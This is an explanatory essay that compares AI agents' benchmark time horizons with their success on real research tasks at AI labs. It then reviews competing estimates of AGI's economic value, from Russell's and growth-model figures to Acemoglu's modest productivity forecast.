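Agents fail at three quarters of the tasks in the bottom row, which involve code that serves a model to users. This counts against the view that coding benchmarks predict real work, because such code is software and programmers can test much of it automatically. Length may partly explain the failures, if these tasks tend to be longer than checking on a training run.

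The variation also makes the upward trend harder to interpret. If researchers split their requests evenly between the top and bottom rows, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) likewise notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the gains. The success rates could also understate how much the models have improved, because OpenAI's researchers have been handing over more high-level work, which may be harder than other tasks of the same length.

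### Naam's 16 minutes

Naam uses these data to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model. His OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

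Time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work (nearly nine hours versus 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

One reply is that the two sets of times are based on different people. The human times in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) come from people new to the project, and an OpenAI researcher who wrote the code last month would be much faster. Naam cites METR's own estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR lists at 160 minutes might take such an expert 16 minutes.

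If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold, or six months of progress at the recent rate. If the factor is only three, an 11-fold gap remains, or about a year. OpenAI says only that its classifier estimates the time "a human" would take, and if that human is new to the project, no correction is needed.

The choice of 80% also matters. METR's success curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two ranges of task length by using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

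| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real-work tasks that models could complete at a 50% success rate grew almost as fast as it did on the benchmark, but the length at an 80% success rate barely grew. This is because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

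These numbers are rough because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons are far below both, so the exact match with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. But METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months would have given 1.9 doublings between March and October, while OpenAI's tasks show about 1.4 at 50% success and 0.4 at 80%. This supports Naam's claim that the gap has widened. How much it has widened depends on the reliability an employer needs, and 80% is the more relevant standard where failures are hard to spot. TechRadar reports that agents' work at OpenAI often needs close supervision because tasks that look finished can contain serious mistakes.

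### From 16 minutes to a month

A work-month of 167 hours is about 626 times as long as 16 minutes, or 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach a work-month in 33 months, in the summer of 2029. If each takes seven months, they would reach it in 65 months, in early 2032. The table compares other starting points.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
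|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 8.8 hours (benchmark-based estimate, 80%) | 4.2 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's tasks, 50%) | 6.2 | 22 months | 44 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80%, Naam) | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |
| 9 minutes (Google's tasks, 80%, Naam) | 10.1 | 36 months | 71 months |

In the two OpenAI rows, performance on real work is about a year and a half behind the benchmark figures at the same success rate, assuming the fast rate of growth. That's a long time for a company planning its budget, but it wouldn't move AGI from this decade to the middle of the century. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings.

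A slower growth rate could move it that far, or at least much of the way. If the 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months, the same 9.3 doublings take almost 15 years. Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important than the 16 minutes in his headline figure. It also has the weakest evidence, since it depends on a few months of data from one company whose mix of tasks kept changing.

### Research that calls for judgment

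Sceptics expect models to be weakest at work such as choosing a new research direction, because no program can quickly confirm a good choice and reward it in training.

Kinniment and colleagues included some work of this kind in METR's November tests. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

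However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A design that meets this minimum standard could presumably still be useless. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

Research can be hard for AI even when the results are easy to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, success is measured by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that METR let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement once METR had ruled out random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1%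 faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

METR estimates that human contributors need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1%. The same $10,000 would therefore buy about 4% from people, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the human time went into ideas that failed, so the hard part is knowing what to try. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

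OpenAI's researchers give a similar account of their own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that they credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. The evidence is only a handful of interviews, but people who expect AI's judgment to improve after its coding would predict this kind of change.

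### More code, but how much more software?

Even successful agents may not produce much more finished work. He et al. found that pull requests (proposals to change shared code) were 2.09 times their baseline. But a pull request doesn't improve the code until maintainers accept it, and they may turn it down.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

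These figures fit a simple bottleneck. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the release takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more. Larger gains would require AI to speed up the other 64 hours of work, much of which calls for judgment.

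Similarly, an elevenfold rise in agent activity at OpenAI has so far come with at most a small rise in the pace of model progress. The company's agents now run for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models as a whole have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. Much of the agents' work is recent and may not have reached a finished model yet.

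Anthropic is the best counterexample, because METR estimated that the company's work had recently sped up 1.9 times and credited most of that to AI. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as confirmation that AI is already making research about twice as fast. Building a better model is real work that involves many people and uncertain goals, so a genuine doubling would be strong evidence that benchmark ability carries over. However, the output was measured with a benchmark index. The Rundown AI also notes that the study had no control group and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

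The people who use these agents value them. Infobae reports that in one poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The 2025 trial is a reason to discount such opinions somewhat. Behavior is better evidence, and OpenAI says that fewer researchers now come to the office hours where teams used to help them fix failed experiments. One team has stopped holding them. The agents are evidently doing some of that work, though answering technical questions is one of the things they do best.

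### What would settle the question

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

The first is a fixed sample of real jobs. A company could draw a few hundred at random from its employees' work, before anyone knows whether AI can do them, and time colleagues who already know the projects as they do the jobs. The person who needed each job done would judge the results without knowing who produced them, and the company would repeat the test with every new model. Because the sample is fixed, changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the comparison, and the timings would end the disagreement about whose hours to count. Timing 100 week-long jobs at $150 an hour would cost $600,000, about as much as 250 days of agent use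 by the median OpenAI researcher.

The two sides predict different results for such a test. If agents start with 80% success on 16-minute tasks and real work keeps pace with METR's recent trend, they will reach that success rate on tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes within a year. They will reach 52 minutes at the older seven-month rate, and 25 minutes if the 19-month rate from OpenAI's data is right.

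The second is a trial that assigns whole teams, rather than single tasks, to the newest agents or to year-old ones for three months, and counts the improvements that end up in finished products. Developers couldn't keep their favourite tasks out of it, and running several agents at once would no longer distort the result. Recruiting teams would be hard, because the median respondent in OpenAI's survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for that long. If teams with the new agents wrote three times as much code but finished only slightly more products, faster progress on coding benchmarks would be a poor guide to AI's economic effects. If they finished twice as many, that would count against the sceptics' view that large gaps in ability on individual tasks matter little to the final product.

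## The case that AGI would be worth many times today's world output

If benchmark gains carry over to real work, AI might eventually do everything people are now paid to do. Forecasters disagree widely about what that would be worth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

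The very large values come from three methods. One adds up the extra income AGI would bring in all future years, another counts the wages people now earn for work AGI could do, and the third uses models of economic growth. All three usually assume an AGI that can do every job, including physical ones. Most definitions of AGI require less than this, and the imaginary office system Clerk would fall far short of it.

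### A tenfold rise in world income

The computer scientist Stuart Russell valued AGI at $13.5 quadrillion ($13,500 trillion) in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His paper *If We Succeed* (2022) explains the calculation. He imagines AI that can quickly learn any task people can do, with robots to do the physical work, and asks what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard, which he defines as the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion a year.

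If the gain lasts forever, its present value at a 5% discount rate is

$674 trillion / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

That total covers all future years, and the gain in any one year is about nine times the output Russell starts from. The table shows how the total changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Present value |
|---|---|
| Full gain starts next year, 5% discount rate | $13.5 quadrillion |
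| 10% discount rate | $6.7 quadrillion |
| Ten-year delay | $8.3 quadrillion |
| Gradual gain over ten years (Russell's figure) | $9.4 quadrillion |
| Gradual gain over twenty years (Russell's figure) | $6.8 quadrillion |
| World reaches $750 trillion without AGI, growing 3% a year | $11.6 quadrillion |

Doubling the discount rate halves the value, and a ten-year delay divides it by 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63. The last row drops the strange assumption that the world economy would stay at $76 trillion forever without AGI. At 3% growth it would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years anyway, so AGI would only bring that wealth forward. This matters less than one might expect, because at a 5% discount rate the years after the 77th make up only about 2% of the original total.

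The calculation also assumes that people everywhere get the benefits. Russell warns that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. But he doesn't assume any new inventions, only that AI would use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. The world's last tenfold rise in output per person, between 1820 and 2010, took railways, electricity, computers and much else.

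Russell assumes the ability and calculates what it would be worth, without using any benchmark. In the same essay, he says that building such a system still needs breakthroughs nobody can predict. For someone who thinks there is a one in three chance of building it, the expected value is a third of his total.

### The world's wage bill

A simpler method starts with what employers pay for the work AGI could do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimates that the world's workers are paid about $50 trillion a year in total. An AI that could do 40% of this work by value would compete for $20 trillion a year in pay. At a 5% discount rate, the full $50 trillion a year has a present value of $1 quadrillion, less than a thirteenth of Russell's figure.

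The wage bill differs from the gain in output. Suppose a company pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, and an AI can do her job with $5,000 of computing. Under the wage-bill method, the gain is $60,000, but the company saves $55,000. If the bookkeeper takes another job, where she produces $40,000 worth of goods, output rises by $35,000 after subtracting the cost of the AI. If she finds no other work, the economy produces no more than before, and the company's savings come out of her lost wages.

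The method can also give too low a figure. At $5,000 a year, small shops that never employed a bookkeeper may buy the service, and no existing wage reflects that demand. Almost all of Russell's tenfold rise is extra work of this kind. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, puts world output in 2024 at about $110 trillion, so the wage bill is less than half of it. If AI replaced every worker for free but produced nothing more, that couldn't even double the economy.

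Nor would AI companies collect $50 trillion, because competition between them would pass most of the savings on to their customers.

The wage bill is more useful for judging how much investors might sensibly spend. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, getting it six months sooner is worth about $25 trillion, ignoring discounting. By coincidence, that is also the optimal AI investment for 2025 in the growth model described in *GATE*.

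This method is the easiest of the three to connect to benchmarks, because its main input is the share of paid work that AI can do. But GDPval tests self-contained tasks rather than whole jobs, so the $3 trillion that Americans earn in its 44 occupations doesn't measure what AI can replace today.

### Machines that can build more machines

Growth models add something that the other methods leave out, which is that the economy can use its extra output to build more AI. They usually start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce:

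Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. In *GATE* the default value of α is 0.35, so doubling capital raises output by only 27%. To double output with capital alone, an economy would need about seven times as much capital. Each new machine adds less than the last because the number of workers stays the same.

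If machines can do all the work, people can build labour as well as capital, so the number of workers no longer limits growth. Doubling capital (K) and labour (L) together doubles output, and the larger economy can then pay for the next doubling.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy might make that transition. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. In the model, machines can do steadily harder tasks over time, and AGI arrives when they can do all of them.

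In the "business-as-usual" scenario, tasks have no maximum difficulty. Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines take over all tasks within 20 years, and output growth eventually settles at 18% a year. At that rate, Russell's tenfold rise would take about 14 years. A more aggressive scenario reaches full automation in five years.

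Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios, because a worker can't earn more than it would cost to replace her with a machine. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages fall at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

The 18% follows from a few numbers. After full automation, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and loses 10 cents of its value. Households in the model choose to save 56% of output, so capital and output both grow by

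0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.18

Worldwide, people now save about 27% of what they produce. At that rate, growth would be 0.27 × 0.50 − 0.10, or only 3.5% a year. In this model, full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if people also put more than half of what they produce into new machines.

They might well do so, because the return on capital would be 40% a year after depreciation, and nearly all income would go to people who own capital and can afford to save. But this is an assumption about savers, and no test of AI can confirm it.

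The input for AI capability is also a guess. The figures of 5 and 20 years come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range for AGI in May 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them. Nobody has measured how much of the world's paid work consists of one-hour tasks, one-week tasks and so on. If researchers knew this, they could convert a time horizon of, say, 40 hours into a share of the economy and use that instead of Hinton's guess.

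### GATE and partial automation

Epoch AI built its growth model, GATE, to connect AI development to the economy in more detail. In the model, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in AI.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks, starts to do more at 10³⁰ operations, and can do everything at 10³⁶. At 10³³, halfway along on a logarithmic scale, it can do 55%. But if full automation takes 10³⁹ operations and the gap between the two thresholds stays the same, AI starts to do more only at 10³³, so a model trained with that many operations can still do only 10%.

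The size of this range comes from work by Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report asked whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth. That report also assumed broadly capable AI. GATE sets the starting share so that the model reproduces today's spending on computing. It cites research linking more computing to better AI performance, but no benchmark shows what share of the world's work a given amount of computing can automate.

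GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one doesn't fully make up for a shortage of another, and the tasks that only people can do limit output. The table uses GATE's default for the strength of this effect and assumes that AI can do an unlimited amount of every automated task. It shows the largest possible rise in the economy's total labour input. Output would roughly match that rise once capital had caught up.

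| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If they can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 10 times | 4 times |
| 90% | about 350 times | 35 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

This explains why growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. An economy that more than doubles its labour input within a few years grows very fast, even though its output would level off if automation went no further. Potlogea and Ho, who helped develop the model, say that growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

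However, the size of the effect depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace each other. At the most pessimistic value GATE allows, automating 90% of tasks raises labour input at most 16-fold if workers can switch tasks, and by only 58% if they can't. Economists who expect modest gains tend to emphasise bottlenecks like these.

The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year while automation is under way. It advises against treating the outputs as precise predictions, and some are clearly wrong. The default settings give world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely and which met with disbelief on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, whereas OpenAI's widely publicised Stargate project was a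 $500 billion commitment.

Potlogea and Ho added investor uncertainty to the model and assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Together, these changes reduced the model's initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone is spending. They admit they don't know the main reason for the gap. Investors may be missing an opportunity, as Potlogea and Ho suggest, but a fifty-fold discrepancy is also a good reason to suspect the model.

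They reply that the main result holds under much harsher assumptions. With those two changes, and with workers unable to change tasks, growth still reaches 12% a year at 40% automation. The model also leaves out any effect of AI on technology outside computing, which would make growth faster.

### When AI also does the research

New ideas let an economy produce more from the same labour and capital. If AI can do research, extra output pays for more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output again. Korinek and Suh add this loop in an extension to their model. Growth then keeps accelerating once

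Γ / ((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1

Γ is the automated share of research, Φ is the automated share of ordinary production, and θ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). If θ is zero and AI automates research and production equally, the threshold is 50% of each. If θ is −2, meaning that ideas get much harder to find, the threshold rises to 75%.

Past the threshold, output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. That can't happen, so the result is best read as growth speeding up until it hits a limit the model leaves out. This version assumes tasks can replace each other more easily than in the main scenarios. With stronger bottlenecks, the last few human tasks would limit output much more.

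Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a RAND report, uses a similar loop to compare two futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI agents can also work and do research on their own, so the labour term in the production function becomes

human workers + ω × AI agents

where ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has built. Sytsma ran both worlds from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

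Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and by 2045 its economy was about three times as large (3.55 times in the detailed results). But a few extreme runs raise these averages. The median difference was 2.6 points, which compounds to an economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, mostly because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

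The gains also depended on what share of researchers were agents. In runs where agents made up more than 90% of researchers, Agent World's growth advantage exceeded 15 percentage points a year by 2045. In runs where they made up 10% to 50%, they added little.

Sytsma is unusually frank about how little evidence supports his AI inputs. He assumes that one agent can do the work of 1 to 10 ordinary workers or 1 to 20 researchers, and labels these ranges "highly speculative (no direct evidence)". He describes the date when agents can start to multiply themselves, which he sets between 2026 and 2030, as "pure speculation". No run includes agents that are worse than the average worker, so the simulation assumes an answer to the central question about AI capability.

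The number of full-time agents that a given amount of computing can support is the most important input, and its range spans a factor of 1,000. Better benchmarks could narrow that range, for example if testers recorded how much computing an agent uses, including on failed attempts, to finish a week's work to a client's satisfaction. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a measurement of the research loop, but it covers only AI research at one company.

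The models also differ greatly on the value of starting sooner. Sytsma estimates that if agents could multiply one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. In Russell's calculation, starting a year earlier is worth more than eight years of GDP. Sytsma counts only gains up to 2045, uses a discount rate of 8%, and assumes that the number of agents grows gradually, whereas Russell assumes that the world becomes ten times richer at once.

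### Energy and materials

AI and robots need electricity, and Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres could require 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. He doesn't model energy separately and assumes his broad input ranges already allow for such constraints. That assumption is hard to accept for runs with thousands of times more agents than people.

A better reply is that people and machines can build power plants. Korinek and Suh count these as capital, along with factories and robots, so an electricity shortage slows growth only until more are built. Land, minerals and sunlight are different because nobody can make more of them. When Korinek and Suh give such fixed resources a 10% share of the production function, growth eventually stops, and wages fall even if some tasks always remain for people.

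However, the economy could grow enormously for decades before that happened. If fixed resources had a 10% share, a thousand times as much capital and machine labour would produce about 500 times as much output (1,000^0.9). With a 30% share, it would produce about 126 times as much.

This reply works only if producers can keep using less of the scarce resource for each unit of output, as the formula assumes. If every robot needs a gram of some irreplaceable rare metal, the supply of that metal limits the number of robots, however small its share of costs is today. The growth models don't establish which case is closer to the truth.

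In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that many objections of this type include no estimate of how much growth the limits would allow. They examined a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as is usual in today's leading economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. This estimate is their judgement, not the result of a capability test, and they warn that it applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

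### Regulation and demand

Governments could also keep AI out of work it can do. AI Frontiers gives the example of medicine, where a system that reads scans well still has to satisfy device regulators, insurers and state medical boards, and where it is unsettled who pays when the system misses a tumour. Optimists answer that profitable technologies usually get adopted in the end, which history supports, though electrification took about 40 years. They also argue that AI could speed up its own approval by handling the paperwork, but that would not help if a legislature is slow because its members disagree.

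Korinek and Suh consider a society that permanently reserves some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. By GATE's default formula, laws that reserved 10% of tasks for people would still allow a 35-fold rise in labour input, even if no displaced worker changed tasks. Under GATE's most pessimistic setting, the same laws would limit the rise to 58%. The effect of such laws therefore depends mostly on how easily the economy can substitute other tasks for the protected ones.

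The remaining doubt is whether anyone would want so much more output. Russell has a good answer, because most people are far poorer than an American at the 88th percentile and would presumably like better housing, medical care and schools. But if wages collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people who own no capital could afford these things only if governments or owners shared the proceeds.

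Output could still grow without that sharing, because the owners of machines would buy more machines. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, 56% of output goes into new capital. World GDP could then reach $750 trillion while less than half of it was consumed, and many people would still lack the living standard Russell had in mind.

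## The case that the gains would be modest or slow

Economists who expect modest gains from AI make two separate claims. The first is that AI over the next ten years will save some money on a small share of tasks. The second is that even AGI that could do most cognitive work would raise output slowly, because the work it couldn't do would limit the gains from the rest. Only the second claim contradicts the very large estimates, because those estimates assume full automation.

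### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, his 2024 working paper, later published in a journal, uses Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly the task's share of the economy times the proportion of its cost saved. If bookkeeping makes up 1% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 20%, the gain is 0.2%.

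Acemoglu's version multiplies three numbers:

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 19.9% is the share of American work that AI could help with. It is based on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time it takes. The 23% is the share of this exposed work that employers could profitably give to AI within ten years. The 14.4% is the average cost saving. It is lower than the labour saving of about 27% suggested by two early experiments, on writing and customer service, because labour is only a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks.

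Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, would therefore be 0.66% higher after a decade. TFP in the American private sector has grown by 1.2% a year since 1950 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*), so AI would add about half a year of ordinary growth.

Because the three numbers are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the result. The 23% has the weakest support. It comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' study of image-recognition systems, which often needed expensive custom training for each workplace, whereas a language model comes ready-made. The 27% is also out of date, since the workers in those experiments used the original ChatGPT or an older model.

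| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI saves 80% of labour time | 19.9% | 23% | 42.7% | 2.0% |
| All exposed work is profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| A middle case for 2026 | 30% | 50% | 26.7% | 4.0% |
| 80% saving and all profitable | 19.9% | 100% | 42.7% | 8.5% |

The inputs to the middle case are guesses. Some systems on Agents' Last Exam cost only a few dollars per completed task, which justifies a figure well above 23%. But the same systems failed more than three quarters of the tasks, and someone has to find the failures, so 100% looks far too high. The middle case is six times Acemoglu's estimate, but it adds only 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

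Acemoglu hasn't raised his estimate of AI's productivity gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as roughly 0.55% over the next decade. That is close to the lower estimate in Acemoglu's original paper, an estimate that assumed AI would save less on tasks where success is hard to define.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, raises the more basic objection that Acemoglu's estimate covers only two of the four channels through which he thinks AI could affect productivity. The estimate includes AI taking over tasks and making workers better at others, but excludes new tasks and further improvements in work that machines already do.

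The improvements may matter a great deal. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a company replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. Savings come later because machines get better at their tasks faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3.6 percentage points a year or more across American business. After ten years at that rate, the machine does the job for about 30% less than the worker would. They calculate that the United States would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950.

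Their evidence for this is shaky, though. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6 points would drop to 0.1.

### Larger estimates of the same thing

In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh compares Acemoglu's estimate with two much larger ones. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7%, or $7 trillion, over ten years. McKinsey estimated a gain of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at a yearly figure more than ten times his.

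| Estimate | What it measures | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.66% in total | ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth | 0.7 points a year | ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | world GDP | 7% in total | ten years |
| McKinsey | economic value of AI, including older kinds | $17.1–25.6 trillion | each year |
| Anthropic | US labour productivity growth | up to 1.8 points a year | ten years |

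Goldman's 7% is about 0.7 percentage points a year. McKinsey's range equals 16% to 23% of world output in 2024, but that is what AI could be worth if businesses used it widely. Part of that value comes from data analysis that predates language models.

Anthropic's estimate is the easiest to compare with Acemoglu's because it uses the same framework. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without its help. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without Claude, which cut the time by about 80%. Extended to the whole economy, this would add as much as 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. The equivalent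 for TFP is 1.1 points, which assumes that workers receive 64% of all income, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*.

Over ten years, 1.1 points a year comes to almost 12%, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. The bottom row of the first table accounts for most of the difference. With an 80% time saving and employers using AI for every exposed task, his formula gives a gain of 8.5%. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how much of the economy AI can affect. They disagree about how much time it saves there and how many employers will find it worth using.

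Anthropic's inputs are probably too generous, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at and Claude judged its own usefulness. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If failures and checking reduce the 80% saving to 40%, the productivity gain roughly halves. By March 2026, *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two methods, gave Anthropic's range as 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. On the other hand, the original estimate assumes that models don't improve after 2025.

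These figures all estimate what AI of roughly the present kind could save on existing work, not the value of AGI. An AGI would raise all three of Acemoglu's inputs at once, and Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes.

### What happens when half of all work is free

For larger changes, economists need to know how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

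Suppose the economy has two groups of tasks that cost the same in total, and σ is one half. Output is then

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a is the amount of work done in the group that AI can do and b is the amount in the other group. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes its group ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes it unlimited and free, the first term disappears and output rises to 2. Half of all work has become free and the economy has merely doubled, with most of the gain coming from the first tenfold improvement. The software team whose coding became instant, and who could still release only 56% more, faced the same arithmetic.

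Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What becomes free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all work | 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
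| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row is the closest to AGI in the usual sense. Labour receives about two thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a remote employee could do at a computer. At their preferred σ of 0.3, an AI with infinite ability at all of that work raises GDP by less than a fifth. If the same held worldwide, the gain would be about $21 trillion a year at 2024 output. Its present value at a 5% discount rate would be about $420 trillion, or about 3% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion.

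The choice of σ matters more than anything else in the table. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a review of many estimates that settled on 0.3. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Making half of all work free multiplies output by 1.8 at the low end of that range and by about 100 at the high end, so the range is consistent with both modest and explosive gains.

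Jones and Tonetti reply that such studies set an upper limit on σ. A company can change which tasks it automates, so capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but weaker evidence about AGI, because those computers couldn't do most jobs.

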